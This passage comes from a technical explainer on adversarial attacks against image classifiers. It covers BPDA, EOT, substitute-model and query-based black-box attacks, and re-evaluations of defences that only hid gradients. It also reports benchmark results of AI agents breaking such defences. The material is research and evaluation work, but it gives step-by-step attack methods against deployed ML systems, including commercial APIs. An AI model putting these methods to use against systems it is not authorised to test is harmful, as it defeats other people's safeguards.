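The smooth function should replace the rounding only in the backward pass. Suppose the score in the pixel example were $10\,(g(x) - 0.52)$, and the attacker replaced the rounding with the identity in both passes. At $x = 0.53$ the score would then be +0.1, so the attack would appear to succeed. But the real preprocessor rounds 0.53 to 0.5, which gives a score of −0.2. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

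BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step follows a slightly wrong gradient. The stand-in must keep these errors small enough for many steps to make progress on average. The identity function is a poor stand-in for some purifiers built on diffusion models, which are generative models that rebuild an image from a noisy version of it. A failed BPDA attack may therefore reflect a bad stand-in rather than a robust model.

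### Expectation over transformation

If a defence draws random numbers at test time, the attacker needs a perturbation that works for most draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes that the objective. For a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, the attacker optimises the average output, and the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

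At each step, the attacker draws $k$ transformations, computes a gradient through each, and uses the average gradient to move the input. The attacker draws new transformations at the next step, so the perturbation can't come to depend on a few particular ones.

In the earlier example, a gradient from one draw gave the wrong direction 40% of the time. If every draw's gradient is equally large, averaging 11 draws reduces this to about 25%, and averaging 101 draws reduces it to about 2%. Averaging $k$ draws divides the noise by only $\sqrt{k}$ but multiplies the computation by $k$. Errors also average out over many steps, so the attacker doesn't need perfect directions. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a defence that randomly switches off some of a network's internal values.

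EOT assumes that each draw has a usable gradient and that the attacker can sample from the right distribution. If the defence is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA to get a gradient for each draw and EOT to average them.

### Reparameterisation

Some defences run a long optimisation loop $g$ on the input before classifying it, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. Reparameterisation avoids differentiating the loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged:

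$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The defended classifier $f(g(x))$ then gives the same answer as $f(h(z))$, and the attacker can run gradient descent on $z$ without touching the loop.

For instance, suppose the loop turns any image into the closest one in which two particular pixels are equal. The attacker picks one number $z$ and sets both pixels to it. The loop leaves this image unchanged, so the gradient passes only through the classifier. If the pixels start at 0.50 and 0.52 and the budget is 0.03, $z$ must lie between 0.49 and 0.53. The attack searches only images in which the two pixels are equal, so it may miss other adversarial examples within the budget.

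Athalye and colleagues tried the method on Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one that a generative network $G$ can produce. They searched the generator's own inputs for an adversarial image near the original:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong. This found an adversarial example for every image, with perturbations about 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier needed. Each took 50,000 steps but less than a minute.

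Yet these examples didn't fool the actual defence. Defense-GAN searches for the closest generated image by gradient descent, which is imprecise, so it changed the adversarial images even though the generator had produced them, and the condition $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ didn't hold in practice. Athalye and colleagues went back to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. Their first result shows that the idea behind the defence fails, since adversarial examples exist among the generated images, but it doesn't measure how robust the implementation is.

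### Taking the gradient from a substitute

An attacker can also leave the target's gradient alone and use another model's. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gives a way to train such a substitute from the target's labels, without its training data:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target for their labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
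4. Make a new image from each old one by shifting every pixel in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for the label.
5. Add the new images to the set and repeat from step 2.

In symbols, if $S_\rho$ is the set after round $\rho$, $\tilde{O}(x)$ the target's label and $J_F$ the matrix of derivatives of the substitute's outputs, then

$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\big\} \cup S_\rho .$$

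The step size $\lambda$ was 0.1 in most experiments. The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's answer changes, so the target's labels for them help show where the target's class boundaries are. When the team added random noise to the images instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

The team first tested its attack on a digit classifier that MetaMind, a company offering automated training, had built from uploaded MNIST images. The team saw only the labels the classifier returned. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images, and 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target. Another started from 100 digits that the team drew with a laptop trackpad, a set that doubled in each of six rounds to reach 6,400. This substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test images correctly, but 78.72% of the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target, so an attacker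 evidently doesn't need an accurate copy.

The number of queries doubles with every round and soon becomes very large. The team therefore added a version that extends only a random sample of the images after the first few rounds. In one experiment, this reduced the total from 102,400 queries to 3,600. This version also helped against the services hosted by Amazon and Google. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified.

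| Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

Both services were easy targets. They classified handwritten digits, and each got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a linear classifier with little protection against the attack described in the first section. The attack could also change each pixel by 0.3, or 30% of its full range, which is about ten times the standard CIFAR-10 budget. With the same 0.3 limit on colour photographs of traffic signs, between 64% and 69% of the examples transferred.

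The previous section's experiment on MNIST networks trained with one-step examples is more informative about gradient masking. It also covered a larger attack size.

| Perturbation in training | Perturbation in attack | Success with the network's own gradients | Success with the substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
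| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The network trained with perturbations of 0.15 was more vulnerable to the substitute's gradients than to its own at both attack sizes, which is a sign of masking. Training with 0.3 almost closed the gap at an attack size of 0.3 and reversed it at 0.4, so the larger training perturbations seem to have avoided the masking. The protection was still limited, since the direct attack succeeded almost 30% of the time at 0.4, above the training size. The transferred attack in the last row succeeded only 10.30% of the time, so testing with transfer alone can understate a model's weakness.

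Adversarial examples made on one model and transferred to another can get past every type of masking, but this depends on the two models making similar mistakes. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports that neural-network substitutes agreed with most kinds of target on 77% to 83% of test images, but with a decision tree on only 48%. The paper also reports results for a neural network tested on adversarial examples made directly on five kinds of model. The network misclassified 38.27% of those made on a neural network and far fewer of those made on the other kinds, down to 0.82%.

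A preprocessor can also change which perturbations work. Uesato and colleagues tested a network that cleans images before an ImageNet classifier sees them. The defended model had 75% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, but 0% when they ran PGD through both networks. Its gradients were usable, and it had looked robust only because the first test used a transfer attack.

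### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the model returns its scores, the attacker can measure a slope by changing one pixel value slightly in each direction and comparing the scores. Repeating this for every value takes 6,144 queries for one gradient on a CIFAR-10 image, two for each value. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the values at once and needs two queries regardless of image size, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

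In each step, the attacker draws $n$ random vectors $v_i$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{J(x + \delta v_i) - J(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i .$$

The attacker then moves the image against $\hat{g}$ to lower the margin and projects it back into the budget. For a single pixel value, each estimate of the slope contains the true slope plus the effects of all the other values with random signs, which cancel over many draws. With 3,072 values of similar slope, the noise in one estimate is about 55 times the slope. Averaging 8,192 draws divides the noise by about 90, to roughly 0.6 times the slope.

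SPSA can succeed where an exact gradient fails because it measures a change over a distance. In the one-pixel rounding example, comparing the scores at 0.46 and 0.42 gives a slope of 25, which has the right sign. In the earlier rippled-loss example, the derivative at the starting point was −10 although the loss rose overall. Comparing the loss at +0.01 and −0.01 gives a slope of about 11, because the ripple has little effect over that distance. SPSA can therefore work against both shattered gradients and bent loss surfaces. It also avoids differentiating through long loops, since the attacker only needs their output.

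The distance has to suit the model. If the attacker in the rounding example compares 0.445 with 0.435, both round to 0.4 and the slope is zero again. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge point out that random elements in a model also disrupt these estimates, and that some robust training methods create a plateau around each training image, so small finite steps don't reveal the slope.

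Attacking without useful gradients can take a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 random directions per step and up to 100 steps per image. That required more than 800,000 evaluations when an attack ran for all 100 steps, although many attacks finished within ten. One defence was so slow that they could test only 100 images.

Attacking without gradients adds almost nothing when a model's gradients are useful. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and only 0.2% of images fooled it under SPSA but not under PGD. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for another robust model, which kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD.

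### Random search

The Square Attack, which AutoAttack includes, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it around simple trial and error. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour value by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with one random sign per colour channel.
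3. Ask the model for its scores. Keep the change if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the model is wrong or the queries run out, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Each square initially covers 5% of the image, about 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. Squares suit image classifiers because the first layer of a convolutional network processes small square patches, and a solid square fills more of those patches than scattered pixels do. With a budget of 0.05 on an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average. When it changed scattered pixels instead, each with its own random sign, it needed 401. On another network the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

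The attack also exposed gradient masking in a well-known robust model, an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, a setting where other researchers had already found that the network's gradients mislead PGD.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, one random start | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 36.0% |
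| SimBA (tests a fixed set of directions using scores) | 75.8% |
| Bandits (estimates gradients from scores) | 32.4% |
| Square Attack, one run | 2.4% |

This doesn't contradict the network's original ℓ∞ result, because the budget is in a different norm. It does show how much results can vary between attacks on the same model. SimBA doesn't use gradients either but did worse than PGD, so a gradient-free search also has to propose changes that are likely to work.

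Random search needs scores that change when the input does. If the model outputs only its top label, most squares leave the output unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which to keep.

### Attacks that use only labels

A label still shows which side of a class boundary an input is on, so an attacker can use labels to search for the boundary. In the rounding example, the pixel starts at 0.44. Suppose the attacker knows that 0.60 gets the other label. The attacker tries the halfway point, 0.52, then keeps halving the distance to 0.44, trying 0.48 and 0.46. All three get the other label, so after three queries the attacker has found that a change of 0.02 is enough.

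In an image, the attacker also has to find the direction in which the boundary is closest. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the model misclassifies. It takes a small random step that stays at the same distance from the original image, then a smaller step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the model still misclassifies it. Over many steps, the image moves along the boundary until it looks like the original. On an ImageNet network, the attack's perturbations were smaller than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack at default settings and slightly larger than those of DeepFool, both of which use gradients.

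The Boundary Attack gains little from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use them to estimate a direction. At a point $x$ on the boundary, they test $B$ small random steps $u_b$ and compute

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b ,$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the model is wrong and −1 if it is right. Steps into the wrong class count positively and the others negatively, so the average points away from the boundary into the wrong class. The attacker moves in that direction, then searches by halving along the line back to the original image until it meets the boundary again, now closer to the original. The estimate only works near the boundary. Further away, every step gets the same label and the average says nothing about direction.

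The attack, which uses only predicted labels, reached a median ℓ2 perturbation of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, where the standard budget is 0.5. The Boundary Attack's medians were 2.78 and 2.34. Defensive distillation made little difference on MNIST, where Chen and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and fooled a distilled network on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. Adversarial training was much more effective. The attack succeeded on only 11% of images with 50,000 queries, though this was still more than the 7.4% for a multi-step gradient attack.

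Later work has reduced the number of queries further. *ADBA* (2024) compares pairs of search directions at an approximate boundary and reports high success rates with few queries on six ImageNet models.

Randomness causes more trouble, because a point near the boundary may get a different label each time it is queried, which can send the halving search in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues had to make that search coarser against a defence that classifies by a vote over randomly altered copies of the input. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts their method to classifiers with random outputs. Targeted attacks on ImageNet also still needed tens of thousands of queries per image. Chen and colleagues suggest that a defender might hinder all such attacks by limiting queries near the boundary, or by assigning low-confidence inputs to an extra "unknown" class.

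## How often has measured robustness been only hidden gradients?

Athalye and colleagues tested the defences in every paper accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Nine papers qualified. They excluded ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box security, and two papers that offered proofs. They attacked each defence within the budget its designers had set, so a successful attack refuted the paper's original claim.

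| Defence | Data set and budget | Accuracy under the new attack | Obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% | Shattered |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% | Shattered |
| Guo and colleagues' image transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% | Shattered |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% | Stochastic |
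| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% | Stochastic |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% | Vanishing |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% | Vanishing |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% | None |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% | None |

The budget of 0.031 is almost exactly the usual 8/255. The ℓ2 budgets are normalised by the number of pixels, so they aren't comparable with the 0.5 used elsewhere. Some of these defences also had a version with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defence alone.

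Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and Defense-GAN partly. The case of local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how far an input lies from its neighbours, is less clear. Its designers proposed it as a way to detect adversarial examples, but it missed high-confidence ones that an attacker had made without knowing about the detector. This failure is little evidence about whether the defence hid gradients.

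The two defences whose published accuracy proved about right were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept the 47% already described. Cascade adversarial training first trains one network and computes multi-step adversarial examples on it. It then trains a second network on those and on one-step examples, while keeping the logits for an image and its altered copy close together. It is a weak defence, with a claimed accuracy of only 16% at a budget of 0.015, where PGD training keeps more than 70%. The claim was accurate because its designers had tested the defence with the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported the poor result.

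Stochastic activation pruning had the opposite problem. It randomly switches off some of each layer's internal values, with odds that depend on their size, and scales up the others to compensate. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues used EOT over many steps and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that had made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, accuracy at 0.031 stayed below 10%.

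### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding comes from the linear explanation of adversarial examples. If the network no longer responds to each pixel in proportion to its value, tiny changes might stop adding up. With ten levels, pixel values of 0.66 and 0.69 are both encoded as 1111110000. An attacker who can change a pixel by at most 0.031 can raise 0.66 only to 0.691, which has the same encoding.

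But an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.68 to 0.711, which flips the seventh entry from 0 to 1. The encoding erases some of the attacker's changes and makes others much larger, so it is not obvious that it should help.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work through the encoding, so its designers built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), which works on the encoded values. Under this attack, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Also training the network on examples from seven steps of LS-PGA raised accuracy to 80%, which is higher than the best figure on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026.

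In the paper's own tests, adversarial examples computed on a standard adversarially trained network, without the encoding, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker can also run this transfer attack, so the accuracy against white-box attackers was at most 67%, not 80%.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked with BPDA, using the smooth stand-in from the previous section.

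| Attack at ℓ∞ 0.031 | Encoding alone | Encoding with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| LS-PGA | 50% | 80% |
| Transfer from a standard adversarially trained network | – | 67% |
| BPDA | 0% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy had already dropped to 1% at half the budget, so the encoding gave no measurable benefit over an ordinary network.

The 30% is more surprising, because PGD training without any encoding keeps 47%. Adding the defence lowered accuracy under attack by 17 points. A defence that hides gradients from the attacker also hides them from the defender's own training. LS-PGA therefore supplied only weak perturbations, and the network learned to resist those but was never trained on the ones that BPDA finds.

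### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

The share of defence papers with an adaptive attack then rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the better tests had produced better defences, so they picked thirteen from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they chose only one. They reported on all thirteen.

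All thirteen defences did worse than their designers had claimed, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the new results. The table shows seven classifiers for which the old and new attacks used the same budget on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | ℓ∞ budget | Earlier attack | New attack | Main fault in the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Followed gradients that the design makes useless |
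| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable gradient |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% | Loss function unsuited to the model |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 35% | 15% | Did not average over the randomness |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, each too small |
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished perturbations, not gradients |
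| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 8/255 | 55% | 37% | Loss rewarded irrelevant changes |

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so a minute change to the image can alter which values survive and make the output jump. Between jumps the gradient is correct but nearly worthless. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps, and accuracy fell to almost nothing.

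The error-correcting defence masked gradients by accident. It gives each class a string of bits, trains a separate network to predict each bit, and answers with the class whose string is closest to the predictions. To produce probabilities and a loss, the code mapped each output to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm. Rounding errors in these steps corrupt the gradient. An attack that removed the unnecessary steps and used a margin loss cut accuracy below 20%, and aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts each, cut it below 5%. The designers had cited their curve of accuracy against attack budget as evidence that they had avoided masking, but the curve still stood near 40% at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any picture plain grey.

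ME-Net deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. The original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions. An attack that did both reduced accuracy to 15%. It also reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%, while the same kind of network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. Adding ME-Net therefore made adversarial training less effective, as thermometer encoding did, and k-Winners-Take-All is a more extreme case.

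The Max-Mahalanobis defence is a mixed case. It trains the network with a different loss, and the largest logit ends up near 0 with the others near −200, a pattern similar to that of defensive distillation. But rescaling the logits, which works against defensive distillation, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. The model assigns the class whose fixed centre is nearest to the network's output, so Tramèr and colleagues directly minimised the distance to a wrong centre, which lowered accuracy much further.

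Hidden gradients account for perhaps four of the thirteen failures, if one counts this last case. Most of the other defences had been tested with weak attacks. Ensemble diversity, for example, trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, which does not hide gradients. The original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and follows the class boundary back towards the original, fooled the model on the remaining images.

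In other cases, a defence seemed robust because the attack optimised the wrong objective. One detector rejects an input if random noise changes its logits in an unusual way, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. PGD produces examples that make the network overconfident, and the detector flags them. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimised examples to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of them.

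Asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains one detector per class to reject altered images of other classes, did best. Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to withstand attack. Its designers' attack raised the scores of all the wrong detectors together, which can leave the answer unchanged. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy to 37% at a 5% false positive rate. That is less than ordinary PGD training achieves, but the robustness is real, and more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about another point.

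### Masking and plain mistakes since 2024

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, looked more promising than most. The defence copies an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and feeds the copies to one network. Small classifiers attached to many of its layers each give a set of logits. An operation called CrossMax combines them in three steps:

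1. For each layer, subtract that layer's highest score, so its favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, return the third-highest of the remaining scores.

This stops one badly fooled layer from determining the answer. The designers reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Attacks on the model also produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Researchers had seen such changes in truly robust models, so they seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

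In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. The larger models behind the 72% were not public. The table starts with PGD, and each row adds something to the one above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
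| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over the noise (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and draws, margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The transfer row is the best evidence of masking. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on that copy, and ran them on the real defence. These worked better than examples computed on the defence itself, so CrossMax had been hiding an attack direction. Most of the measured robustness came from hidden gradients, but not all of it, since an undefended network would end up near 0%.

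The first version of the re-evaluation reported near-zero accuracy, which Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced to a bug. A loop ran PGD up to 20 times and measured the perturbation budget each time from the previous output instead of the original image, so the perturbation grew by about 8/255 per round and could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected figures. They now recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and checking them with a separate program.

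Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. This doesn't conflict with the 13.8% for the public version, but the higher figure comes from the designer's own attack, and a better attack might lower it.

SABRE's apparent robustness came from an error in its evaluation, since the defence itself did not hide gradients. SABRE is a preprocessor that appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, with a claim that attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the test code used BPDA with the identity function in place of the preprocessor on the backward pass. SABRE was already differentiable, so BPDA replaced a good gradient with a worse one. When Carlini removed the line of code that applied BPDA, accuracy fell to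 0%.

The designers accepted this result and released a revised version that rounds pixel values, and here the masking was in the defence. They had written a rounding function that was supposed to be differentiable. For a scaled pixel value $u$ it computes

$$r(u) = \lfloor u \rfloor - c\,u + s(u),$$

where $s(u)$ is 1 if the value should round up and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a small constant. Away from the jumps, $\lfloor u \rfloor$ and $s(u)$ don't change, so the derivative is $-c$. Its sign is wrong for every pixel, and an attacker who follows it moves away from the adversarial examples. BPDA was the right tool this time, and it raised the attack's success on CIFAR-10 to 100%, though on a network that Carlini had trained. A third version rounded with no smoothing and scored 90%, until Carlini ignored the rounding during the attack and got 0%. In a fourth, PGD made the model more accurate,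 and stepping in the opposite direction left 4%. All of this is Carlini's account.

Gradient masking can be strong even when nothing in the defence obviously causes it. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained it on adversarial examples for one epoch or less, at a very low learning rate. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a shortcut connection, which usually helps gradients flow. Yet plain PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points.

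Black-box attacks could partly get past a single classifier with a denoiser in front, so Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and picked one at random for each query, which defeated those attacks too. With adversarially trained classifiers, the combination's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. They built it as a demonstration and did not present it as a defence. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but a team that ran AutoAttack itself on a similar model could easily believe the result, as Boytsov and colleagues say they did.

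Some undefended models other than quantised networks also mask gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one image classifier that reads marks on ballots kept 16% accuracy under an attack that could change every pixel to any value, which should have reduced accuracy to 0%. Adversarial training can also mask gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that in some training runs of TRADES, a popular variant, masking makes the measured robustness too high.

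### How many defences can AI agents break?

Re-evaluating a defence by hand is slow, which is one reason the counts above are so small. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test whether language models could do this. They started from 612,495 papers, narrowed them to 211 defences with public code, and got 46 of those to run. Some had several implementations, which gave 51, and adding 24 defences rewritten as clean teaching exercises brought the total to 75. An agent gets the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and it counts as breaking a defence if it cuts accuracy to less than half the accuracy on unaltered images.

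| Agent | Date of result | Exercises (24) | Research code (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The July figures come from the published version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

A failed attack doesn't show that a defence is robust. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could turn only 31 of the 51 defences into a working function from image to probabilities. It made 22 of these differentiable, found a useful one-step attack on 13, and broke 11 with a multi-step attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Gradients were still a major obstacle, since Claude couldn't get a useful one from 18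 of the 31 defences it could run. A successful attack isn't conclusive evidence against a defence either, because some implementations were simplified or badly tuned.

The benchmark seems to have no published score for a 2026 model. The latest model on its public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 37% figure is almost certainly too low for current agents. In the related field of attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented attacks which outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

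### What kind of sample is this?

Adding these cases up would not give a valid failure rate, because only the 2018 study covered every paper that met a fixed rule. Its seven out of nine is a true rate for that conference. But with only nine papers, even if they were a random sample of similar defences, the data would fit any underlying rate from about 45% to 94%.

The other studies selected defences more freely. Tramèr and colleagues chose for variety, as did AutoAdvExBench, which included only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. Those variants are the defences most likely to hold, so leaving most of them out makes the sample look worse than the field. Re-evaluations of a single defence, such as SABRE, start from a result that somebody already found suspicious, and a researcher who fails to break a defence has little to publish. But most defences have never had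 a serious outside attack, and nobody knows how they would do.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) reports a broader test with milder results. It describes a tool that searches for an attack suited to each defence, tried on 24 of them. For ten, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. For the other fourteen, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack's or stronger, but any gains were smaller. An automated search can miss attacks that a person would find, so those fourteen defences may still be weaker than measured.

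The suspicion of masking is sometimes wrong. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. One collapsed under adaptive attacks, but those that rebuilt more realistic images lost only a little accuracy. For the best of these, the attack with the true gradient was the strongest or close to it at ordinary budgets, as one would expect if the gradient were not hidden.

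## How can hidden gradients be told from real robustness?

When PGD fails to fool a model, either the model is robust or PGD has missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of the second case. Most of them follow from the fact that an extra option can't leave an attacker worse off, because the attacker can ignore it. If an attack with more options does worse, it has missed adversarial examples.

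- Single-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attacker could take one step of full length and stop, so the best iterative attack is at least as good as any single-step attack. If PGD does worse, it has probably got stuck at a local optimum.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run the black-box attack.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 they can already turn every picture the same grey. The model then gives them all the same label, which is right for at most 10% of CIFAR-10.
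- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. As the linear digit example showed, random noise should do far less than a perturbation that follows the gradient. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example and the gradient attack found none, the gradient is not helping.
- A larger budget doesn't help. A budget of 16/255 allows every perturbation that 8/255 allows, so accuracy under the best attack can't rise. It also has to reach zero eventually. A short flat stretch is possible in a robust model, but a long one suggests that the attack is failing.

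Mądry and colleagues ran all five checks on their adversarially trained networks. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may miss some cases of masking.

### Combining the results of several attacks

Suppose a team tests a model on 100 images with three attacks that share the same budget. The model classifies 62 images correctly under PGD, 48 under a single-step attack and 41 under examples transferred from another model. The first two warning signs are present, so the team should distrust the 62%.

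The true robust accuracy is at most 41%, because the transferred examples make the model misclassify 59 images. Each error proves that an allowed perturbation can fool the model on that image, even though PGD failed to find it.

The 41 remaining images may not all be safe. Suppose the single-step attack fools the model on 9 of them and PGD on another 4. Only 28 images survive all three attacks, so the team should report 28%. Taking the worst result for each image never gives a higher figure than the strongest single attack, and it gives the same figure only if the other attacks fool the model on no further images. Even 28% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a certified defence comes with a proven lower bound.

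### AutoAttack

AutoAttack applies this image-by-image rule to a fixed set of attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, chose four that fail for different reasons:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
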